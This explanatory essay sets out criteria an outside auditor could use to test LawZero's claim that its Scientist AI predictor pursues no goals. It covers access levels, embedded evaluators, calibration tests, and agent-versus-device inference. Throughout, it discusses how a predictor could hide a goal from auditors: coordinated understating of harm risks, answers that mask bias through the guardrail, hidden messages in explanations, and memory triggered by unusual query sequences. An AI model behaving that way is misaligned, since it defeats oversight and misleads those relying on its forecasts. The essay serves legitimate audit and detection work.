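# Testing a claim of non-agency: criteria an outside auditor can apply to a goal-free AI predictor

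## What a goal-free predictor is said to be, and what an outside auditor can see

A goal-free predictor is an AI system that answers questions about the world and has no preference about what happens as a result. Most systems that AI companies sell in 2026 are instead assistants trained to please their users or agents that carry out tasks with tools. The most developed proposal for a goal-free predictor is Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to agents, with three uses: speeding up scientific research, checking the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and helping to build smarter systems more safely.

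LawZero followed this in July 2026 with a formal safety case. Its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes an AI that makes predictions "without pursuing goals of its own". That is a factual claim about software, but it is not obvious how an outsider who may never have a copy of the model could check it.

### The predictor and the code around it

The design centres on a predictor, which LawZero calls Q. Q takes a statement in ordinary language and returns a probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the example input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

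LawZero wants this number to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability you get by starting with a prior (the probabilities before any evidence) and updating it on data by the rules of probability. For example, suppose a bag holds either three red balls and one blue, or one red and three blue, with even odds. Someone draws a red ball and puts it back. The chance that this is the mostly red bag is now 3/4, and the chance that the next ball is red is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. Two people who share the prior and saw the same draw must both answer 0.625, even if one of them has bet on blue. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls its predictor disinterested in this sense. The prior, the data and the type of model determine the answer, and the answer's consequences don't affect it.

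A real network only approximates that number. Bengio and colleagues allow for errors caused by a bad prior or too little data or computing power, so a wrong forecast is not by itself evidence of a goal.

LawZero relies on two features of the training to keep goals out of the predictor. The first is contextualization, which rewrites the training data to separate facts from reports of what somebody said. If the internet filled up with pages declaring the Earth flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to say so too. After contextualization, each page is only a record that a certain source made the claim, and the predictor has to work out separately whether the claim is true. The second is a training signal that never depends on the consequences of the predictions. Neither feature exists yet as a finished product that an auditor could test. The July paper specifies contextualization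 as a list of requirements, not a completed algorithm, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described the work in March as under way.

The scaffold is ordinary code around the predictor that selects the questions and handles the answers. It also runs the guardrail. LawZero gives the example of a user who submits the statement that steps X, Y and Z will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns the statement a probability of 55 per cent. Before releasing that answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a harm on the designers' list if the user sees the 55 per cent, and the probability if the user sees nothing. In the example the risk with release is 30 per cent, and the user receives only a symbol that reads "noprediction". Bengio and colleagues state the rule in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The scaffold withholds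 an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, α. If the risk without release were 1 per cent, a rise to 30 per cent would add about 3.7 to the log-odds, using natural logarithms.

### Which object the claim is about

An auditor could examine the trained predictor, the answers the scaffold releases, or the whole system, and a verdict on one does not carry over to the others.

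The scaffold withholds some answers because of what they would bring about. LawZero therefore designed the pattern of released and withheld answers to favour some outcomes over others. An auditor who saw only that pattern and concluded that the predictor has goals could be raising a false alarm, failing a system that has none. The opposite mistake, a false pass, is also possible, because the guardrail might happen to filter out exactly the answers that would show a predictor's bias. The guardrail is not an independent check either, since its harm estimates come from the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues build their safety argument around this weakness. For them, the dangerous predictor is one whose harm estimates are too low in a coordinated way across many questions.

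A few lines of code that query a perfectly neutral predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, and then take that action, would make the whole system an agent. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system, and they place any agency the system needs in the scaffold, where people can read the code. According to LawZero, the safety case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes, and it is currently researching agentic extensions.

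It is a little unclear which components count as part of the predictor. Scientist AI also has a component that proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning for the predictor to weigh. Fornasiere and colleagues call it the generator and place it outside the part that must be neutral. They think it may even produce self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator that evaluates them is sound. In the July paper, an "Explainer" does the same job, and Q stands for the full prediction, including any answer that averages over the Explainer's suggestions. An auditor would have to ask which of these the developer means by "the predictor" before running any tests.

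### Agency as a matter of degree

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three components. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it. *Intelligence* is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and reasoning. Each comes in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. LawZero aims for high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

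On this account, "non-agentic" is a weaker claim than "has no goals". A system with firm goals but no means of acting on them would score low on agency, yet it would still be unsafe to connect to the internet. The pillars also differ in how hard they are to check. An auditor can list affordances by reading the scaffold and seeing what it connects to, and can estimate intelligence with test questions. Goal-directedness is the main difficulty in the audit because it has no comparably easy measure.

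The definition is also strict. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) has no preference if its training simply maximises the probability of the observed data, but has one if its makers artificially give one category double weight. By that standard, a spam filter is slightly goal-directed if its makers penalise blocking a real email twice as heavily as missing spam. An auditor therefore needs some idea of how much goal-directedness is too much, because a yes-or-no test will fail a lot of harmless software.

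Definitions of having a goal fall into three families, and LawZero's texts draw on all of them. On a behavioural definition, a system has a goal if its outputs reliably produce an outcome that outputs not aimed at it would almost never produce. Bengio and colleagues call this the "behavioral signature" of intention. On a causal definition, a system has a goal if the consequences of its outputs influence those outputs. LawZero explains the word "care" this way in a footnote. On a mechanistic definition, a system has a goal if some process inside the network represents outcomes and searches for outputs that would achieve them. Bengio and colleagues concede that such an "inner optimizer", hidden in the weights behind coherent explanations, remains a concern.

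### Why somebody else should check

LawZero has an interest in Scientist AI being judged goal-free, because it promotes the system as a guardrail for other companies' agents. A guardrail with a hidden goal could be worse than none, because people would rely on it. Any developer that made the same claim would have a similar interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that third parties are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. Bengio is one of the paper's many listed authors, so the point should not be controversial at LawZero.

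Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would be the simplest remedy, but this is unlikely to happen with a powerful predictor. An auditor should therefore plan to work without them. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated because people could misuse it. Published weights would come without the guardrail, so anyone could put the toxin question to the bare predictor.

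### Five levels of access

What an auditor can test depends on what the developer opens up.

| Level | What the auditor can do | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send questions and read answers | Training, internal states, the effect of releasing an answer |
| Staged access | Query, and also control whether, when and to whom answers go out | Training, internal states |
| Process access | Read training code, data records, logs and the rules for choosing among candidate models; possibly have the developer retrain on request | Internal states of the finished model |
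| Hosted inside access | Have the developer run the auditor's analyses on the model's internal states | The weights themselves, and whatever the developer's machines do not report |
| Weights | Hold a copy and run any analysis on it | How the training went |

These kinds of access do not form a strict order. An auditor who holds the weights may still not know how the developer produced them, which matters because the claim depends so heavily on training. Query access also comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. The answers may come straight from the predictor, or they may pass through the scaffold first, in which case the auditor is testing the released answers.

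### What auditors have in late 2026

Until recently, outside auditors usually had query access to a finished product. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Apollo Research is itself an outside evaluator, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that such evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

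Brundage and colleagues also propose grading audits by four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1, their recommended baseline, matched the best audits being done when they wrote. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more non-public information and has them rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any materially significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. The scale measures how far an auditor has to take the developer's word, which is separate from the five levels of access. For example, an auditor might read every training log LawZero has and still be unable to show that the logs belong to the model under audit.

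Outside evaluators gained more access to the largest AI companies during 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot in February and March for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that this access included raw chains of thought, the text a model generates on the way to an answer. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

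Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that the company, the first to do so, had started to give a METR team such access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model architecture. The missing architecture matters most for a test of goals, because an analysis of internal states has to start from knowing what states there are. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

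METR does not need approval, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risk, but Anthropic can require redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but he defended them and described the study as separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. An auditor of a predictor could likewise end up publishing a conclusion without the evidence for it.

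OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The resources on offer include model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, and training and evaluation data, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Several of the arrangements come close to what an auditor of a predictor would want:

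- Apollo gets training data and records of interventions in training, which amounts to partial process access. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, a near relative of LawZero's claim about its own training.
- Goodfire will analyse model internals. This is the nearest thing to hosted inside access, although the main audience for the results is OpenAI's own researchers.
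- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to samples from its checkpoints.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The conditions have drawn complaints. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo may interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good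 Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

These published terms don't provide for weights to leave the developer, and they don't seem to include anything like staged access. That second gap is unsurprising because the evaluators study agents and safeguards, and controlling who reads a forecast would tell them little. For a predictor, staged access may be the easiest useful addition a developer could make to query access.

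Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. On paper, this covers query access and much of process access. But a private auditor can share in these powers only if the Commission appoints it. The powers also apply to general-purpose models on the EU market, and Scientist AI, an unfinished research system, is not yet on that market. For now, its auditors have only the access LawZero agrees to give.

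## Writing the claim so that it can fail

Nobody can test the claim "the system has no goals" as it stands, whatever access LawZero grants. The claim covers every outcome a system might conceivably favour, so an auditor who has ruled out a thousand of them still has endlessly many left to test. It also doesn't specify what would count as evidence against it. A critic can describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal (the next section discusses this problem), and a developer can attribute almost any odd result to ordinary error.

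Bengio and colleagues define a more precise version, which they call consequence-invariance. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answer stays the same when we swap two future outcomes wherever they appear in a question, provided that the prior treats them as equally probable and the past does nothing to settle which will happen. For example, if a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two towns gets a new hospital, a predictor that gives one town a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4 is not consequence-invariant.

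Few real questions are decided by a fair coin, though. To prove a violation, an auditor would need a swap that leaves the prior unchanged and still fits with the rest of the world, and it is hard to see how anyone could construct one for an election or a war. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the property as a specification rather than "a practical black-box test".

The auditor therefore needs narrower claims. Each should come with a criterion of non-agency, meaning an observation that would count against the claim and a rule, written beforehand, for deciding when it does.

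### Five things to settle before the test

Suppose a developer sells its predictor as a guardrail to other AI companies. One goal worth checking for is keeping those customers happy, which the predictor could serve by playing down their risks. An auditor might write: "When we ask the bare predictor whether a customer will have a security incident in the next three months, its average answer is no more than five percentage points below the share of customers that go on to have one." That sentence can turn out to be false. It settles five things:

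| What to settle | In the example | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The predictor without its scaffold | The guardrail's filtering may cause or hide the result |
| Range of questions | Security incidents at customers within three months | A bias on a few questions vanishes in a large average |
| Favoured outcome | Customers look safe | The auditor can always find some outcome that the errors happen to favour |
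| Size of effect | Five percentage points | Every real predictor fails |
| Access | Query access, plus records of what happened | Nobody knows who could repeat the test |

The range of questions matters because a ten-point bias on 100 questions out of 10,000 moves the overall average by only a tenth of a point. The favoured outcome has to be named before testing because an auditor who tries 20 possible outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

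The smaller the effect, the more forecasts the auditor needs. If about 20 per cent of customers have incidents, a test on 100 forecasts has a standard error of 4 points, so a five-point gap could easily appear or disappear by chance. With 1,600 forecasts, the standard error falls to 1 point. These figures assume that incidents are independent, but one flaw in widely used software could hit many customers at once.

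Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem specifies both the outcome, a harmful event that the designers name in advance, and the size, a limit on how far the system may raise the log-odds of that event. But the result depends on two quantities that nobody can compute directly: the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, and how far training increases that share. To test the assumption that the share is small, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the developer train many predictors from different random starts and that red-teamers search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none wouldn't prove it. An auditor would need process access to get the training runs.

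### Trying the criterion on known systems

A clearly worded criterion may still measure the wrong thing. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a report on a Brookings Institution workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators borrow the idea of construct validity from psychology and other fields. A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. An auditor can check whether a criterion for goals does this by trying it on systems already known to have or lack goals.

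The auditor needs some reference systems with goals, such as a small predictor deliberately trained to favour one company, and some without, such as a table of past frequencies or an exact calculation for the bag of red and blue balls. The most useful are goal-free predictors that could be mistaken for systems with goals. One trained on bad data will make errors that lean in one direction, and one that correctly predicts what a con artist will write next will produce text that reflects the con artist's goals. A criterion that classifies either predictor as having goals of its own would raise false alarms in a real audit.

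The criterion must also not let a useless system pass by default. A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is perfectly consequence-invariant, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because no swap can change its answers. A fairly good predictor can fail a strict reading of the same condition just because its errors are uneven. A practical criterion therefore needs some tolerance for error and a minimum standard of competence.

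Log loss is a better measure than calibration for setting the minimum standard of prediction. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, the events it rates at 20 per cent happen 20 per cent of the time. If a fifth of all customers have incidents, a predictor that assigns 20 per cent to every customer is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish careful customers from reckless ones. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. The constant 20 per cent forecast has an average log loss of about 0.50, using natural logarithms, and the auditor could require the predictor to beat that by an agreed margin. Withheld answers must also count, or a scaffold that always returned "noprediction" would pass every test.

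### A classifier that counts one class double

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a preference as a broken symmetry. Their double-weighted classifier is simple enough to work through and would make a good reference system.

Suppose the classifier estimates whether patients have a disease. Among patients with a given set of symptoms, the true proportion is p, and the classifier reports q. Ordinary training minimises the expected log loss, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p. Now the makers double the weight on the disease. Training minimises −2p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) instead. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

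q = 2p/(1 + p).

The classifier reports a true 0.5 probability of disease as 0.67, and a true 0.2 as 0.33. At 0.5 the evidence favours neither answer, so the classifier's lean towards disease breaks the symmetry. If the makers moved the extra weight to the other class, it would lean the other way.

An auditor with query access and the patients' eventual diagnoses could catch this with a calibration check, because only half of the patients to whom the classifier gives a probability of about 0.67 turn out to have the disease. Asking for the probability of no disease would not help, because the classifier would output 0.33 and the two probabilities would add up to 1.

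The same example shows why percentage points can be a poor unit for a tolerance. Double weighting adds the same amount, ln 2 or about 0.69, to the log-odds of every report, but the gap in percentage points varies, peaking at about 17 points when the true probability is about 41 per cent. When the true probability is 1 per cent, the report is about 2 per cent. That error is within a five-point tolerance, even though the reported risk is about twice the true risk. Guardrails deal largely with rare events, so log-odds are a better unit for them.

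An auditor cannot tell from a failed calibration check where the bias came from. Suppose the makers use no extra weight, but their training data contain twice as many sick patients, relative to healthy ones, as the real population does. The classifier then learns the same formula as the double-weighted one. By Fornasiere and colleagues' definition, the double-weighted classifier has a preference, while this one was only trained on a bad sample. Their outputs are identical, so the auditor needs the training code and data records to tell them apart. A calibration check can also miss a forecast that brings about the outcome it predicts, because that forecast will look accurate. A later section covers this problem.

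### Tools, outputs and memory

The easiest checks in the audit don't require the auditor to look for goals. In the first, the auditor lists every tool the system can call, every network connection and every kind of output, which requires the scaffold's code and deployment settings but not the weights. In LawZero's design, the outputs are a number with a fixed count of binary digits, the "noprediction" symbol and, optionally, a written explanation. A page of explanation has room for a much longer hidden message than a number with seven binary digits, which can take only 128 values.

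The inventory establishes the system's affordances, meaning the ways it can affect the world. Even a published forecast is one, because people act on forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat releasing a prediction as an action.

The other easy check is for memory. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to be stateless, meaning its answer depends only on the current question and it keeps no writable memory between questions. This makes it harder for the predictor to carry out any plan that requires keeping track of progress. An auditor with query access can ask the same question in a new session, then among other questions in a different order, then after a long run of other questions, and compare the answers.

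Two features of the design could cause a false alarm here. When the predictor averages over randomly sampled explanations, its answer can vary between identical runs, so the auditor should measure that variation first and look only for differences beyond it. The guardrail may also use past questions to determine what to release. An auditor who tests through the scaffold might see an answer disappear after certain earlier questions and wrongly conclude that the predictor itself retains them.

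A predictor can pass falsely too, because its memory might activate only after an unusual sequence of questions that the auditor never tries. It is safer to read the code as well and confirm that the predictor has nowhere to store anything. Even a stateless predictor can receive its old answers if the scaffold includes them in the next question. LawZero would also allow a later version to train on records of what happened after an earlier version's forecasts.

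A system can pass both checks and still have a preference. The double-weighted classifier has one output and no memory, yet every answer it gives is biased towards disease. A predictor also does not need memory to coordinate its answers. The same weights produce every answer, so it could understate a thousand related risks without remembering any of them.

### Scoring agency with a checklist

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the Functional Intentionality Test, which is meant to rate agency directly. Its five dimensions come from the criteria that courts and philosophers use to infer intent. Evaluators score each dimension from 0 to 4 by watching what the system does, without access to its weights or training data, and take the unweighted average. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta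 and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts and revises them on its own initiative would score about 3.0, or level 3.

They do not score a predictor, but their descriptions of the levels suggest how an accurate and stateless one would do:

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Holding on to a goal despite distractions | 0 |
| Foresight | Reliably forecasting many branching possibilities | 4 |
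| Volition | Starting tasks without a prompt | 0 |
| Temporal commitment | Sticking to a plan through interruptions | 0 |
| Coherence | Reasoning consistently across contexts | 4 |

The average is 1.6, which is level 1 and in the range Chiappetta and Mahari call reactive. That seems about right, but the whole score comes from being good at prediction. A stricter evaluator might count foresight only when a system uses its forecasts to choose actions. The predictor would then average 0.8 and drop to level 0.

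A bigger problem is that a predictor with a hidden goal could pass. Even if it served that goal in every context, and an evaluator spotted this and gave it full marks for purpose, its average would rise only to 2.4. That is level 2, which Chiappetta and Mahari give as an example of a suitable ceiling for a deployed system. The evaluator would more likely miss the goal, because none of the five dimensions measures which outcomes the forecasts favour. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that the test is a measurement proposal, that its thresholds are provisional, and that nobody has yet shown that different evaluators would agree on the scores.

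An older checklist is harsher on predictors. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

- *Underspecification*: it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- *Directness of impact*: it affects the world without a human in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: it acts as if its makers designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective.
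- *Long-term planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, "and/or" makes predictions over a long time horizon.

Minimising log loss is a quantifiable objective, and a forecast of rain in 2030 has a long time horizon. A stateless predictor could therefore score high on goal-directedness and long-term planning even if it has no goals. Its score for directness of impact would depend on the scaffold. It would be low if a person reads the answers and high if the answers automatically block another AI's actions. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopted the same four characteristics but described long-term planning as making plans and carrying them out step by step. Under that definition, the predictor would score close to zero on long-term planning. The predictor behaves the same way under both definitions, so a total score reported alone partly reflects which definition the auditor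 used.

### Is agency worth certifying?

Tabassi and colleagues doubt that who counts as an agent deserves so much attention. They point out that what people call a system doesn't change what it can do, and that focusing too much on whether it is "agentic" can distract from what it does, how it fails and what effects it has. On this view, an auditor of a guardrail should spend the time checking whether it stops dangerous actions.

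This is a convincing argument against labels, but tests of function cover only the situations somebody thought to test. A guardrail also has to judge new situations, where it matters a great deal whether its errors are scattered or all in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 risky turns each, the guardrail would have to approve 10,000 bad replies. If one in 100 comparably accurate predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The figures are illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a goal could link the errors, since a single preference might produce all 10,000, and a good average score on a test of function would not rule that out.

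The two positions are also closer than they look. Tabassi and colleagues favour rating systems on separate dimensions, and suggest goal-directedness as one of them. On the other side, *AI Safety* (2026) treats LawZero's predictor as a supervisor whose forecasts complement independent verification and operational controls, so even if an audit found no goals in the predictor, someone would still need to test what it catches as a guardrail.

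The wording of the verdict may matter outside the audit. Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)* describes the test as a way to identify systems that warrant closer scrutiny or liability. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent when tracing blame to the people behind it. If courts did so, a developer could present a certificate that reads "non-agentic" in a dispute about behaviour the auditor never examined. A finding about security forecasts for the guardrail's customers and a five-point gap would be much harder to use that way.

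## Deciding between an agent explanation and a mechanical one

If a predictor's answers lean towards a particular outcome, that alone doesn't show that the predictor is pursuing a goal, because a fixed rule with no goal could produce the same answers.

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for when talk of goals is justified. The test uses a strategy he calls the intentional stance. You treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. If this strategy yields many reliable predictions of the system's behaviour, then on Dennett's view the system has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

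By this standard even a thermostat has a goal, though a very minimal one. You can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. You can also predict the behaviour of the lectern in Dennett's lecture room by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, and he invented the desire to fit that prediction.

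A good predictor, much like the thermostat, can be described as an agent or as a mechanism. "It wants its answers to be accurate" predicts its output, but so does "it reports the probability that the evidence supports". An auditor who took the first description as evidence of a goal would fail every competent predictor. LawZero's claim is about preferences over what happens in the world, so the goals worth testing for are those that would make the predictor's answers less accurate.

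### How much depends on the observer

An engineer who understands the thermostat's wiring doesn't need to mention its desires, which suggests that whether it has any depends on who is looking. Dennett discusses an extreme version of this objection, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could predict the movement of every particle in our bodies would never need to mention our beliefs, so it might seem that we would have none from their point of view.

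Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. The Martians could predict each movement without noticing what the movements have in common. You can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett considers the facts about how well it works "perfectly objective".

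According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in alternating runs of ten black and ten white, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white, repeated, with these exceptions" takes fewer, unless the list of exceptions is too long.

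Several patterns can meet this condition at once. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who both get rich betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and expects few. Dennett thinks two accounts of one person's beliefs and desires might likewise do equally well in the long run and still disagree about a crucial case, with no deeper fact to show which is right.

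Two auditors could end up like Jones and Brown, with one describing a predictor as protective of its developer and the other describing it as a device trained on too many press releases. They would expect the same answers to nearly every test question, but might expect very different behaviour once the predictor is guarding a new kind of AI agent.

### Why more answers don't settle it

No number of questions is guaranteed to separate an agent description from a mechanical one, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study how a machine could infer what people want from what they do. They split behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible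 with any behaviour, because you can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

Imagine a predictor that always plays down security risks at its developer's customers. Here are three explanations:

- It wants the customers to look safe, and it is good at getting what it wants.
- It wants the customers to look dangerous, and it reliably picks the answer that serves this goal worst.
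- It wants nothing, and it follows a fixed rule that produces these answers.

All three imply the same answer to every question. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the behaviour completely, so asking more questions would not help.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. A few extra lines of code can derive the behaviour from any such pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanation with no goal is among the simplest available, because it only adds a reward of zero to the behaviour. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs.

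These results hold for what Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable programming languages. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their argument for this relies on human biases being messy, so it may not apply to a predictor with one crude goal.

A developer can always say that a system is "just a fixed rule", and a general preference for simplicity will never give an auditor a strong reason to reject that answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need extra assumptions about what an agent is likely to want and how competently it pursues it. In an audit, someone has to write down those assumptions before the test.

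### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They define a device as a rule that takes the history of inputs and outputs and gives a probability for each possible next output. They define an agent by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually picks the action that serves that goal best. The observer makes a list of each, gives every entry a prior weight, and computes the average probability that each list assigns to the observed behaviour. If D is the average for devices, A is the average for agents, and the two start at even odds, then

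P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

The averaging penalises long lists. A developer could add a separate rule for every possible pattern of answers, and one rule would fit perfectly, but its weight would be so small that it would hardly raise D.

Under this definition, a system can be an agent without planning ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well without searching through future moves. Describing the network mechanically means listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of its behavior. A stateless predictor could likewise be best described as an agent.

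Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their list of agents had four goals, one for each balloon. Their devices chose the next move from the previous move and whatever was in the cell ahead, which allows about 10^14 different deterministic rules. The experimenters could steer the triangle along any path and compute how well each list explained it. Their scores translate into these odds:

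| Path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Making 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also clearly classified as a device, although "it wants to avoid walls" sounds natural. The slow route to the blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient to be detectable. The balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it at all was strong evidence of agency.

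One result that would worry an auditor comes from a test in which the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation won easily when the list of possible agents included some that change their goals. If the list had included only agents that keep one goal, the device explanation would have won by about a trillion to 1. A predictor might similarly favour one company in questions about lawsuits and a different one in questions about elections. An auditor who considered only single, fixed goals could then wrongly conclude that the predictor has no goals.

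On the random path, the device explanation beat the agent explanation, but a fair four-sided die would have given those moves about 20 times the probability that the devices did, so neither list explained the path. An auditor should therefore include pure chance as a benchmark. Without it, a "device" result may only mean that the device explanation fit less badly than the agent one.

Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. In a gridworld, a computer can work out the best move for every goal. But an auditor of a predictor has to work out which answer would serve which outcome, and this may be a matter of opinion.

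An auditor is better off with short lists that everybody can read. Orseau and colleagues consider including every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight, which would avoid having to choose the lists. But some of the device programs would contain a general interpreter for agents, so any agent could be described as a device by adding the interpreter's fixed length. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem but can create the opposite one, where everything looks like an agent because the calculation doesn't penalise agents for their planning. They suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate, but there doesn't seem to be a neutral setting.

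### Twenty questions

Suppose an auditor asks a predictor 20 questions that bear on an outcome E, such as a particular company winning a contract. The auditor compares each answer with a reference forecast and records whether the answer leans towards or away from E. Sixteen of the 20 lean towards E.

A device with no bias would lean each way half the time, so the probability of this sequence would be 0.5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^−7. If an agent wants E and leans towards it with probability 0.9, the probability is 0.9^16 × 0.1^4, or about 1.85 × 10^−5. The evidence favours the agent explanation by about 19 to 1.

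That calculation is only fair if the auditor named E beforehand. Suppose the auditor instead had 100 possible outcomes in mind and noticed only afterwards that the answers favoured E. The other 99 goals have no bearing on these answers, so each gives them the same probability as the unbiased device does. The sequence's average probability over all 100 goals is then about 1.13 × 10^−6 under the agent explanation, and the odds drop to about 1.2 to 1.

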